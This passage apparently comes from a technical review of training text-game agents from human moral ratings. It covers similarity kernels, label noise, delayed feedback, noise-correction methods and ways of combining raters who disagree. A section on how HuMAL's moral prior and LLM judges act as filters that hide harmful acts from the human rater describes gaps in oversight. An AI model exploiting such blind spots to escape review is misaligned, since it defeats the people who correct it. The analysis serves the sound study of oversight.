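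Their agents get a table with a number for how similar each pair of actions is. Mathematicians call such a measure of similarity a kernel. An agent predicts the score of a new action from the scores of actions similar to it. In the simplest case, with two rated actions that are equally similar to the new one and a starting guess of 50 out of 100:

prediction = 50 + c (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

Here c is the similarity between the new action and each rated one, d is the similarity between the two rated actions, and y₁ and y₂ are their ratings minus 50. Suppose the owner rates stealing candy at 10, so y₁ is −40, and the similarity between stealing candy and pocketing a coin is 0.5. After this rating, the agent predicts 50 + 0.5 × (−40) = 30 for pocketing the coin. If the owner also rates a second action at 10, and that action is just as similar to pocketing the coin but unlike stealing candy (d =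 0), the prediction falls to 10. If the second action is almost the same as stealing candy (d = 1), the prediction stays at 30.

Ratings of nearly identical moments are mostly wasted. HuMAL avoids only exact repeats, so it could count a kitchen where one object has moved as a new moment.

Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. For each of ten values, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100, and the agent had to learn each action's average rating. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs. The agents used similarity tables from 20 language models, which the researchers compared with the human judgements. The rank correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best model was far from matching people's judgements.

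Each agent learned from 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps it got a random choice of ten, picked one and received its score with a little random noise. Any action with a score below 50 counted as bad. Wynn and colleagues then stopped the learning and tested the agent on the other 25 actions. They ran this 100 times for each language model and calculated how the agents' results correlated with the match to human similarity:

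| Value | Mean score while learning | Bad actions while learning | Mean score on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
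| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Agents with more human-like similarity tables scored higher while learning all ten values, and did better on new actions for nine. They took fewer bad actions while learning six of the values, but slightly more for morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion. Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra bad actions scored just under 50 and that these agents took far fewer severely bad ones. The direct evidence for faster learning comes from an earlier simulation, in which the researchers built the similarity table from the moral scores themselves and then corrupted it, so a perfect table already contained much of what the agents had to learn.

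Difficulty is the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because how hard an action is depends on each person's abilities, so people share no common standard that the similarities could reflect. They describe the effect on new actions as not significant, although the correlation of −0.24 is about as large as the positive one for enjoyability. People's similarity judgements still had some use for difficulty. An agent that used them averaged 66 on new actions, while one that judged similarity by the length of the description averaged 43. For morality, the same two agents averaged 71 and 52.

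The correlations might exist only because language models with more human-like similarities are also better in other ways. To check this, the researchers moved each model's table step by step towards the human one. Performance improved for every model, which is good evidence that the similarities themselves matter.

The experiment used more data than it appears to. Scoring actions on one value took 1,000 ratings, on top of about 28,000 similarity judgements. The same similarities can be used for every value, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of actions, so 5,000 actions would make about 12.5 million pairs. For a whole game, the similarities have to come from a language model. The scores were averaged over 20 people in the United States, so the agents learned the group's values rather than one person's.

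Chat models may need few ratings for values that most people share. When Wynn and colleagues gave nine chat models a text version of the morality task, even the worst took fewer than three bad actions on average. Ratings would then matter most where a person disagrees with most people, but a general model's similarity judgments may help less in those cases.

### What the filter hides

HuMAL needs fewer ratings mainly because it uses its moral prior to select which actions the rater sees. The model that needs correcting therefore also determines which of its mistakes the rater can find. If the prior classifies a lie to a guard as an ordinary remark, the rater never sees the lie.

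Retraining will correct some of these errors. After she has rated several thefts, the retrained prior may recognise others it used to miss, for the same reason that Wynn and colleagues' agents could score new actions. This works for harms that resemble the ones she has rated. If those were all thefts and fights, the prior may still miss lies.

The filter also hides cases where the prior wrongly blocks a harmless command. The agent hardly ever uses such a command, so it rarely appears in a playthrough for the rater to approve. She mostly sees acts that look suspicious enough to ask about but not bad enough to block. Shi doesn't say how high the prior's estimate must be for a moment to count as morally relevant, so it's unclear how wide a range of acts the rater sees.

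Keeping only the best playthroughs leaves out more, because harmful acts in low-scoring ones go unrated. An agent that attacks a guard and dies at once scores poorly, so nobody rates the attack. The game itself discourages acts that end it early, but agents still do harm while failing, and some failures carry no penalty. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such a selection can miss. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by language-model agents as helpful, neutral or wrong. Across four sets of tasks, 32% to 65% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, against 4% to 14% in successful runs. "Wrong" here means mistaken or counterproductive, not immoral. The labelling rule also inflates the contrast, because steps that build on an earlier error count as wrong too.

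Selecting cases by disagreement has a similar weakness. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) skips any pair of segments on which its reward models mostly agree. If the models all make the same mistake about a pair, the person never sees that pair. Shared mistakes are likely when the models have learned from the same ratings, and even more likely when they share one language model, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

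The simplest remedy is to use some of the ratings for moments drawn at random from all playthroughs, including failed ones. Fan and colleagues ran a similar check on their labels. Their labellers had seen suggestions from three language models, so a separate group relabelled 100 random runs without seeing the suggestions. The new labels matched the old ones on 84% of steps. Two labellers who both saw the suggestions had agreed on 89%, so the suggestions probably hadn't distorted the labels much.

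In HuMAL, 100 random ratings would use about a tenth of the budget. They would reveal a common kind of missed harm but probably not a rare one. If one unflagged step in a thousand is harmful, 100 random steps have less than a 10% chance of including one. Even if all 100 are harmless, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 1,200 harmful acts over 40,000 steps.

To find rarer harms, a designer could run a second, differently trained model on every step and show the rater the moments that this model flags as harmful and the prior does not. The rater could also rate a few blocked commands from the list of proposals, without the agent carrying them out. To measure how well such remedies work, a researcher could use the labels from Hendrycks and colleagues to count the harmful acts that the rater never sees because of the prior. Shi does not report this count.

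### Models that rate every step

Process reward models are reward models that score every step of a piece of work. In mathematics, developers first trained them on very large sets of human labels, such as PRM800K, a 2023 dataset of about 800,000 labels, each on one step of a worked solution. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent's steps differ from lines of algebra because some of them, such as sending an email, can't be corrected afterward.

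In one study, 20 language models judged agents' steps. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, gave the same label as people for 81.6% of steps, but it found the first wrong step in only 65.8% of runs. Even the strongest models tended to label too many steps as helpful. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later.

A limited number of labels can improve a judge considerably. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their runs, which contain roughly 6,800 labelled steps, and its agreement with people on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task appears in five runs, so some test runs may share tasks with the training runs.

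Newer judges come closer to people on some questions. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol whole runs by computer-using agents, each with a list of subgoals, and scored its answers against human labels. Their measure counts rare answers as heavily as common ones, and 100 is perfect:

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it aim at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
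| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Judging all 305 tasks with the model cost about $250, while a human labeller spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. The model did worst on the two questions that people also agreed on least. It marked 5.1% of cases as infeasible, compared with 15.3% for people, so it was again too optimistic.

*ClawTrack* (2026) reports much closer agreement. Three experts and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 agent turns on four qualities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Agreement was 0.851 between the model and the experts' average, and 0.874 among the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, and the task-specific instructions everyone used probably made agreement easier.

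These studies measure whether a step is correct or useful, so they offer only indirect evidence about moral ratings. Moral judgements are probably more like the questions about progress and feasibility than the one about completion, because they depend heavily on interpretation. The tendency to approve too much is a particular problem when the judge is used as a filter, because the rater never sees the harmful acts it approves. A designer can compensate by lowering the threshold at which the judge refers a case to the rater, but the rater then has more cases to rate.

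Someone also has to check the stand-in against the person it replaces. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that training and evaluating an agent with the same family of judges is circular, and suggests evaluating it with an unrelated judge or with human labels kept out of training. If HuMAL's designers set aside 100 of the 1,048 ratings, they could measure an agreement of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. The set would also need enough acts that the rater marked as wrong. If it contained only random moments and 95% of them were neutral, a model that always answered "neutral" would agree with her 95% of the time.

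## Errors and inconsistency in ratings

Checking a model against a rater's own labels works only if those labels are right. A rater can press the wrong key, miss a line of text or answer the same question differently on two days. Researchers call such errors label noise, which here means the difference between the rating she gave and the one she should have given by her own standard. A rating that she would stand by is not noise in this sense, even if other people would dispute it.

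### Random errors and one-sided errors

Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings because some ratings are too high and others too low. If the errors all go in one direction, more ratings only reinforce the wrong lesson.

| Source of error | Example | Random or one-sided? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She means −2 and presses +2 | Mostly random |
| Late rating | Her −2 for "take all" arrives after the agent has gone north | One-sided: later actions get the blame |
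| Fatigue | She stops reading the scenes | Random if she guesses, one-sided if she keeps pressing 0 |
| Drifting standard | After fifty thefts, she marks theft −1 instead of −2 | One-sided |
| Misread situation | She missed the line in which the owner offers the food | One-sided: she repeats it whenever she misses the line |
| Real uncertainty | She can't decide whether a starving player may take the bread | Varies from one occasion to the next |

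People seem to make few slips that they notice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one of the paper's studies, participants could take back each choice before confirming it, and did so in under 2% of trials. Inattention is more common. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025), a larger study of the same kind, excluded 183 of 1,410 participants (13%) for failing attention checks.

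Simulated raters usually make only some of these errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a common set of simulated mistakes to ratings of single robot runs. In its noisier condition, the simulation flips 20% of the labels and drops 25%. It also imitates a short-sighted rater and one whose answers are partly random. The set doesn't include raters whose standards drift or who misread the scene.

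With real people, errors can be hard to tell from opinions. Kharyal and colleagues found that participants often gave different ratings to robot clips with similar built-in rewards. They take this as a sign that people care about things the reward leaves out. Inconsistency would produce the same pattern, and only repeated ratings of the same clip could separate the two explanations.

### Late ratings

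People need time to react, so a fast agent may act several times before a rating arrives. Knox and Stone dealt with this in TAMER by spreading each rating over recent actions. They assumed that the rater had one action in mind and that her delay followed a known probability distribution. Each action's share of the rating is the probability that she meant that action.

In their car task, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, and they assume that the rater's delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Suppose a rating arrives just as an action ends. That action began 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for the rater to have reacted, so it gets no credit. The previous action ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. Only 0.10 seconds of it falls inside the 0.4-second window, so it gets 0.10 / 0.4 = 25% of the credit. The two actions before that get 37.5% each.

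TAMER then uses these shares c to blend the features x of the recent actions, and applies its usual update to the blend:

x̄ = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + …

w ← w + α [f − w · x̄] x̄

A harmless action that comes just before a bad one will get some of the blame. Over many ratings, it should also appear next to actions that earned praise, so these errors partly cancel. But if two actions nearly always occur together, the agent can't tell from the ratings which one the rater objected to.

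*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network and a much wider window, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. The program compares the rating with its prediction for each recent action separately, instead of blending the actions, and gives more weight to the actions the rater more probably meant. With 15 minutes of feedback, this trained an agent that played the Atari game Bowling better than people do, so a rough guess about the delay can be good enough. *GUIDE* (2024) has people rate continuously by moving a mouse. It assumes one fixed delay for everyone, while noting that different studies have reported different delays.

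Ratings can become useless if training ignores the delay between an action and its rating. In maze experiments in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), adding human feedback to the reward helped the agent when the feedback was immediate, but when it came late, the agent did about as well as one with no human feedback.

Distraction and trust cause longer delays. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied experts who take control of a simulated vehicle when it makes a mistake. Some experts didn't react in time, and others waited to see whether the vehicle would recover. An expert who takes over just before the vehicle hits a tree teaches it to avoid trees, but not to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues expect such delays to grow as the agent improves and the expert trusts it more. They reduced crashes by asking the expert afterwards roughly how late each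 intervention was, and using the answers to work out which earlier actions were at fault. A rater who has come to trust an agent may also let small wrongs pass, though the study covered interventions rather than ratings.

Reaction time hardly matters in a text adventure, because the game waits for the next command and HuMAL's rater works from stored playthroughs. But she may still learn too late that an action was wrong. If the agent gives a stranger a bottle and the text reveals ten turns later that it held poison, correcting for a delay of a few seconds won't connect her rating to the gift. It would be simpler to let her select the action she wants to rate.

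### How often people change their moral answers

Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly gave people the same choices between patients over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and asked each person for up to ten sessions of 60 choices. Each patient had four or five listed features, such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Six choices, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial, appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the choices harder to recognise. The results cover the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

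| Repeated choices | Answers matching the person's usual choice, first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.0–99.5% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Designed to be controversial | 89.7–95.3% | 85.8–87.9% |

In the first study, only the choice with 89.7% stability divided people. The paper's abstract says that answers to controversial choices changed 10–18% of the time, but its tables show about 10–14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six choices.

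These percentages understate how often two answers conflict, because they compare each answer with that person's most common answer. Someone who answered the same choice 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on this measure. Based on the averages and the spread between people in the second study, two answers by the same person to the same controversial choice would differ about a fifth of the time.

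People seem to have answered inconsistently because they were unsure about close calls, not because they rushed. For each controversial choice in the second study, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual one (for one choice, 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1). They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

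Keswani and colleagues repeated the test with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Depending on the choice, 6–20% of answers changed on average, and people changed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, which suggests that some people's standards drifted. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others changed without a clear pattern. The models' error rates were 5–16% higher for the least stable people than for stable people.

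There is less evidence on moral rating scales, since both kidney studies used choices between two patients. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. They also cite findings that people's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which uses rating scales, are not perfectly repeatable. Neither involved rating an agent's actions. A five-point rating can change in more ways than a choice between two patients, but some changes wouldn't matter. For example, HuMAL's prior treats −1 and −2 alike, so only a move between "wrong" and "neutral" or better would change what it learns.

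HuMAL can't measure its rater's consistency because the rater never rates the same moment twice. A designer could mix 60 early moments into later rounds and count how many ratings change. If 12 change, random errors should make about half of them harsher and half more lenient. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so it would suggest that the rater's standard had drifted.

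### What a known error rate can correct

Suppose a rater labels 40% of actions immoral, and gets each action wrong with probability 0.15, whether it is immoral or not. This probability is the flip rate. If p is the true share of immoral actions, then:

0.40 = 0.85 p + 0.15 (1 − p)

p = (0.40 − 0.15) / 0.70 ≈ 36%

Out of 1,000 actions, about 357 are immoral. She labels 304 of these correctly but also mislabels 96 harmless actions as immoral, so almost a quarter of her "immoral" labels are wrong. The formula gives the right share of immoral actions but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It also magnifies chance variation, so she needs about twice as many ratings as an error-free rater to estimate the share equally precisely. With a flip rate of 0.40, she would need about 27 times as many.

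She could instead rate each action three times and keep the majority answer. This is wrong only if at least two of the three ratings are wrong:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 6%

The cost is three times the work. HuMAL's average of 1,048 ratings would cover only 349 moments.

Repeats help this much only if her errors are independent and equally likely on every action. Suppose instead that 30% of the actions are so hard that her ratings of them are no better than coin tosses, and that she always gets the rest right. Her average error rate is still 15%, but taking the majority of three ratings doesn't lower it, because the majority of three coin tosses is also wrong half the time. Moral ratings are probably closer to this second case, since nearly all the wavering in the kidney studies came from controversial choices.

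Neither the flip-rate formula nor repeated rating removes a one-sided error. Suppose a rater never slips, but misreads the game's description of abandoned houses and thinks that people live there. She therefore labels some harmless acts, 15% of the total, as theft, and calls 40% of all actions immoral when the right figure is 25%. The flip-rate formula lowers this only to 36%. Rating every action three times leaves it at 40% because she makes the same mistake each time, and her consistency makes her error rate look like zero. To find the mistake, she needs new information, such as a fuller description of the scene.

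A single flip rate is also too crude for a five-point scale, on which people probably confuse neighbouring points more often than opposite ends. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that Dawid and Skene introduced in the 1970s. Each rater has a table, called a confusion matrix, that lists the probability of each answer for each correct label. A five-point scale needs 20 separate probabilities per rater. Algorithms can estimate these tables by comparing several raters' answers, but a designer with only one rater needs some actions whose correct label is known.

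### CANDERE-COACH: finding the wrong labels

In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) try to identify individual wrong ratings during training. Their agent learns from ratings of +1 and −1 with Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH. They add a classifier, a second network that predicts the teacher's rating from the situation and the action.

The program repeatedly draws a batch of stored ratings and calculates the classifier's loss on each one. If the classifier gives +1 a 90% chance, the loss is 0.11 when the teacher's rating was +1 and 2.30 when it was −1. The program keeps the ratings with the lowest losses, up to the share assumed to be correct. With an assumed error rate of 30%, it keeps 179 ratings from a batch of 256. It then flips the ratings with the highest losses, because when only two ratings are possible, the opposite of a wrong one must be right. Finally, it trains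 both the policy and the classifier on the kept and flipped ratings. The method relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a wrong rating has a high loss early in training.

The classifier first needs some error-free ratings. It needed 20 to 25 in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, compared with a budget of 1,000 noisy ratings. It needed 12 in Door Key, where the agent finds a key and opens a door. It needed 150 in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, compared with a budget of 5,000 noisy ratings.

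The researchers compared the method with Deep COACH agents that had the same number of error-free ratings, using ten runs for each:

| Task | 30% of ratings wrong | 40% of ratings wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Learned well, while Deep COACH was unstable | Learned, but unstably, while Deep COACH failed |
| Door Key | Did better than Deep COACH | Did better than Deep COACH |
| Lunar Lander | Did best, while Deep COACH missed the success mark of 200 points | Did best, but also missed the mark |

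The abstract's claim that the agent learns with up to 40% of the feedback wrong is generous for the hardest task. At 30% errors in Cart Pole, even a version that only discarded suspect ratings raised the share of correct ones from 70% to about 95%. At 40%, the share was lower and unstable. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH slowly learned Cart Pole even with 40% errors and no filter, because the random errors averaged out. With only 1,000 ratings, it got worse over time.

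A trained program, rather than a person, rated the agent's actions. It gave +1 when the agent chose the action the program would have chosen, and −1 otherwise. Li and colleagues then flipped ratings at random and gave the algorithm the number flipped. If a designer assumes 30% errors and the real figure is 10%, the algorithm will wrongly discard or flip at least a fifth of the batch. The researchers also tried starting the classifier with noisy ratings. This worked with 10% or 20% errors, but performance began to suffer at 30%.

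A more worrying problem for moral ratings is that the method treats unusual ratings as mistakes. Suppose a rater lets the agent take any ownerless object except coins from the dead. Her few objections to taking the coins contradict the pattern in her other ratings, so the classifier may flip them. On a five-point scale, it also isn't clear which rating should replace each one. It would be safer to show her the suspect ratings again and let her decide.

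### Correcting for errors without finding them

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, leave the suspect labels alone and correct the reward instead. They trained agents to operate desktop software, using a vision-language model as an automatic judge. The judge looks at the final screenshot and gives r = 1 if the task seems complete, and 0 otherwise. On tasks kept out of training, the researchers measured how often it misses a success (e₊) and how often it passes a failure (e₋). The agent then receives:

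corrected reward = (r − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

This is the flip-rate formula applied to a single judgement, with separate rates for the two kinds of error. If the judge misses 10% of successes and passes 20% of failures, the formula changes a rating of 1 to 1.14 and a rating of 0 to −0.29. The corrected ratings then average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed on three benchmarks. The trained agents used a separate model for each operating system:

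| Benchmark | Before training | Judge's raw reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

On average, the corrected reward raised the original agent's success rate by 12.6 percentage points, 5.1 points more than the raw reward did. It isn't obvious why the correction should help. With fixed error rates, it subtracts one constant and divides by another, so whatever behaviour earned most before still earns most. Sumyk and Kosovan note that, in expectation, this kind of rescaling doesn't affect their type of algorithm. The advantage over the raw reward may come from the changed size of the rewards, which can affect training in practice. Some of it could be chance, since the results don't show how much runs varied.

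If a human rater flips labels at a fixed rate, all the averages likewise move towards the middle but keep their order. This can still cause trouble when an agent uses a threshold. If HuMAL's prior learned from labels with 15% errors, it would give even a clear theft an estimate of about 0.85, so a threshold of 0.9 would not block the theft. The order of actions changes when error rates differ between kinds of action. If the rater notices every theft but overlooks half the lies, the agent will learn that lying is more acceptable than the rater thinks it is.

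Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, therefore estimate separate error rates for each item. Let μ be the chance that the rater calls an immoral act acceptable, and ν the chance that she calls an acceptable act immoral. If L₁ is the model's usual loss for the label "immoral" and L₀ its loss for "acceptable", an "immoral" rating gets the loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − ν) L₁ − μ L₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

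When both error rates are 0.15, the corrected loss is 1.21 L₁ − 0.21 L₀. A similar formula covers "acceptable" ratings. Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the error-free loss on average if the error rates are right.

Those error rates can't be estimated from noisy ratings alone. If a rater calls 40% of some group of acts immoral, she may be right every time, or the true share may be 36% with a flip rate of 0.15. CleanRM therefore also uses a small set of clean ratings. It matches noisy items to clean ones so that the matched items differ as little as possible overall in content and label. Training adjusts the error rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar items. In the researchers' experiments, this did better than earlier noise-correction methods. They suggest getting clean ratings from experts or repeated labelling. But an outside expert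 can't say what one person's own standard calls for, so here a clean rating would have to be her own answer after she has read the whole scene and had time to think.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) presents a method for pairwise comparisons that needs no clean data. It reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns a very low probability, then uses the trained model to pick out probable mistakes. The method assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability, which is reasonable when a rater slips in an easy case. In a close call, each answer has a probability near 50%, so the method can't tell which one is a mistake, or whether either is. The researchers cite reports that more than 25% of the feedback in a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic is inconsistent,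 and some of that feedback may involve close calls.

### Should wavering answers count as errors?

Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two chatbot replies, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They suppose the true preference is for the practical reply, so an annotator who picks the sympathetic one has made an error. But someone who thinks both replies are good can pick different ones on different days without making a mistake. Correcting one of those answers would teach the model a firm preference that the person doesn't have.

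A designer can keep the uncertainty by training on fractions. If a rater calls taking a lantern "wrong" in two sessions and "neutral" in a third, a majority vote would label it wrong. A fractional label, often called a soft label, would be 2/3, and the loss would be:

loss = −(2/3) ln P − (1/3) ln (1 − P)

This is lowest when the prior's estimate P is also 2/3. The agent could then block actions with high estimates, allow those with low ones and ask about the rest. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that difficult choices are the most informative about where a person draws the line, so discarding unstable answers would remove much of what the designer wants to learn.

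However, tiredness also makes raters answer inconsistently, and an agent shouldn't mistake that inconsistency for moral doubt. Keswani and colleagues argue that alignment methods should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue or inattention. They add that choices alone don't show why someone changed. For example, the participants who came to use fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or may just have wanted to finish sooner.

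The simplest way to find out whether a rater is torn about an act is to ask her. A separate "I can't decide" button would help, because a 0 on HuMAL's scale can mean either that the act is harmless or that she is torn. After a break, the designer could also show her the acts she wavered on again, with the full scene, and ask for her reasons. If she still gives different answers, a soft label is a fair record of her view.

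The agent still has to act on that uncertain label. As Boerstler and colleagues note, a choice between two kidney patients matters to the patients even if a person is indifferent between them. When refusing does little harm, as with most lanterns, a designer can block acts that have even a moderate chance of being wrong. If the player will starve without the bread, refusing isn't safe either, and the agent should ask the rater before it chooses.

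## Whose values: combining raters who disagree

Two people asked whether a starving player may take the bread can give firm, opposite answers. Neither has made a mistake by their own standard, so correcting errors won't resolve the disagreement. If both people's ratings train the same agent, someone has to decide how to combine them.

Such disagreement seems common in text games. Crowd workers in the study by Ammanabrolu and colleagues matched the full Jiminy Cricket label for a scene only 24% of the time, though moral disagreement is just one of the reasons.

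### What the 24% figure measures

Seventy-one workers took part, and each scene got five sets of answers. The workers had the same list of examples as the benchmark's own annotators, so a lack of guidance doesn't explain the gap. Agreement fell as the labels became more detailed:

| What has to match | Worker and benchmark | Two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 67% | 83% |
| Good or bad, and whom the act affects | 50% | 70% |
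| Both of these, and severity | 24% | 35% |

The right-hand column uses a looser standard of agreement, at least in the first two rows, because workers could tick several categories and the researchers counted any overlap as agreement. Even so, two workers gave the same full label only 35% of the time, so the benchmark disagreed with a typical worker not much more often than another worker did. Chance also accounts for some of the agreement. The workers' Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 for good or bad and 0.17 for the full label.

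The workers also judged 16 turns of play together, whereas the benchmark labels each act without regard to what happened earlier in the game. They classified "the actions taken in this game" from the player's perspective, so a worker who saw the player steal a key and then free a prisoner with it could reasonably tick both good and bad. Workers found no moral significance in 19% of the scenes, although the benchmark labels every one.

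The 24% figure is therefore good evidence that a detailed label doesn't reflect everyone's view, but weak evidence of how often people's morals differ. Each of the five people answered only once, so we can't tell whether someone who disagreed would give the same answer on another day.

### Telling disagreement from error

A designer has to ask each person more than once to tell whether raters hold different views or just rate inconsistently. Suppose one rater gives an action −1, −2 and −1 on three occasions, and another gives it +1, 0 and +1. Each is nearly consistent, with averages of −1.33 and +0.67. The average of all six ratings is −0.33, a mild disapproval that matches neither rater's view.

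Comparing variances shows how much of the spread comes from disagreement. (The variance here is the sum of squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the number of values.) Each rater's own answers have a variance of 0.33, while the two averages have a variance of 2. Errors alone would make averages of three ratings differ with a variance of about 0.33 / 3 = 0.11. So:

disagreement = 2 − 0.11 = 1.89

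share of variation due to disagreement = 1.89 / (1.89 + 0.33) ≈ 85%

The same six ratings could instead come from one person who gives −1, 0 and +1 and another who gives −2, −1 and +1. The overall average is still −0.33, but the estimate of disagreement falls to zero, because each person's ratings vary far more than the two averages differ. A designer who stored the ratings without the raters' names couldn't tell the two cases apart.

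Two raters and one action are too few for a reliable estimate, so a designer would average these variances over many raters and actions. The method also counts some mistakes as disagreement, because it can't distinguish a rater who misreads the scene the same way every time from one with firm and unusual moral views.

Comparisons have a similar problem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 result. Two comparisons per person can tell them apart under fairly mild assumptions.

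A model can learn that people's judgments vary more in some cases than in others, even if nobody recorded who made which judgment. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) trains a reward model to output a range of scores for each chatbot answer instead of a single score. The researchers tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version of the model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained on the helpfulness data alone, and 77% when trained on the harmlessness data alone. The figure fell to 53% when the two were mixed without labels, a sign that the data lacked important information.

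They then made a second version cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious model. On ordinary questions about helpfulness, the cautious model's accuracy was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. An agent could score actions in the same way and avoid those that some raters might find very wrong. However, the range of scores widens when a single rater wavers as well as when raters disagree, so it can't replace repeated ratings.

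### Different uses of the same scale

Two raters can also agree about an act and still rate it differently. One may save "very wrong" for killing, while another uses it for anything illegal. Survey researchers have long known that people use the same answer scale differently. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues described a survey that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, although Mexican voters had recently voted a ruling party out of power. Both groups also read short descriptions of the same fictional people and rated how much say those people had. The Chinese respondents counted a smaller amount of influence as a lot, and correcting for this reversed the result.

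The same remedy would suit moral ratings. Every rater could score a few fixed scenes, such as a lie to a guard, the theft of a coin and a killing in self-defence. If one rater gives the theft −2 and another gives it −1, but both rate taking the bread slightly lower, they may differ only in how they use the scale.

A common shortcut is to subtract each rater's average from their ratings and divide by the standard deviation of those ratings. This gives harsh and lenient raters the same average, but it assumes that harshness is only a habit. A rater who averages −0.5 where others average 0 may believe that more of the agent's actions are wrong, and the shortcut would remove that disagreement from the ratings. Fixed scenes don't fully solve this problem, since two people can also disagree about how bad those scenes are. It helps to describe the scenes in enough detail to leave little room for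 moral dispute.

### The combining rule is a moral choice

Suppose 100 people rate taking the bread and, after any correction for scale use, sixty give it +1 and forty give it −2. The majority approves, but the mean is −0.2, a mild disapproval. Nobody has made an error, so collecting more ratings won't resolve the disagreement. The designer has to decide whether forty strong objections outweigh sixty mild approvals.

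An agent usually has several actions to choose from. Suppose it can also ask the owner for the bread, or shout for the owner. The sixty rate asking 0 and shouting −1. The forty rate asking +1 and shouting 0. Four rules for combining these ratings give the following scores, and the highest score in each row wins:

| Rule | Take the bread | Ask the owner | Shout for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
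| Majority votes won against the other actions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda count: average share of people who prefer it to each other action | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Rating by the less satisfied group | −2 | 0 | −1 |

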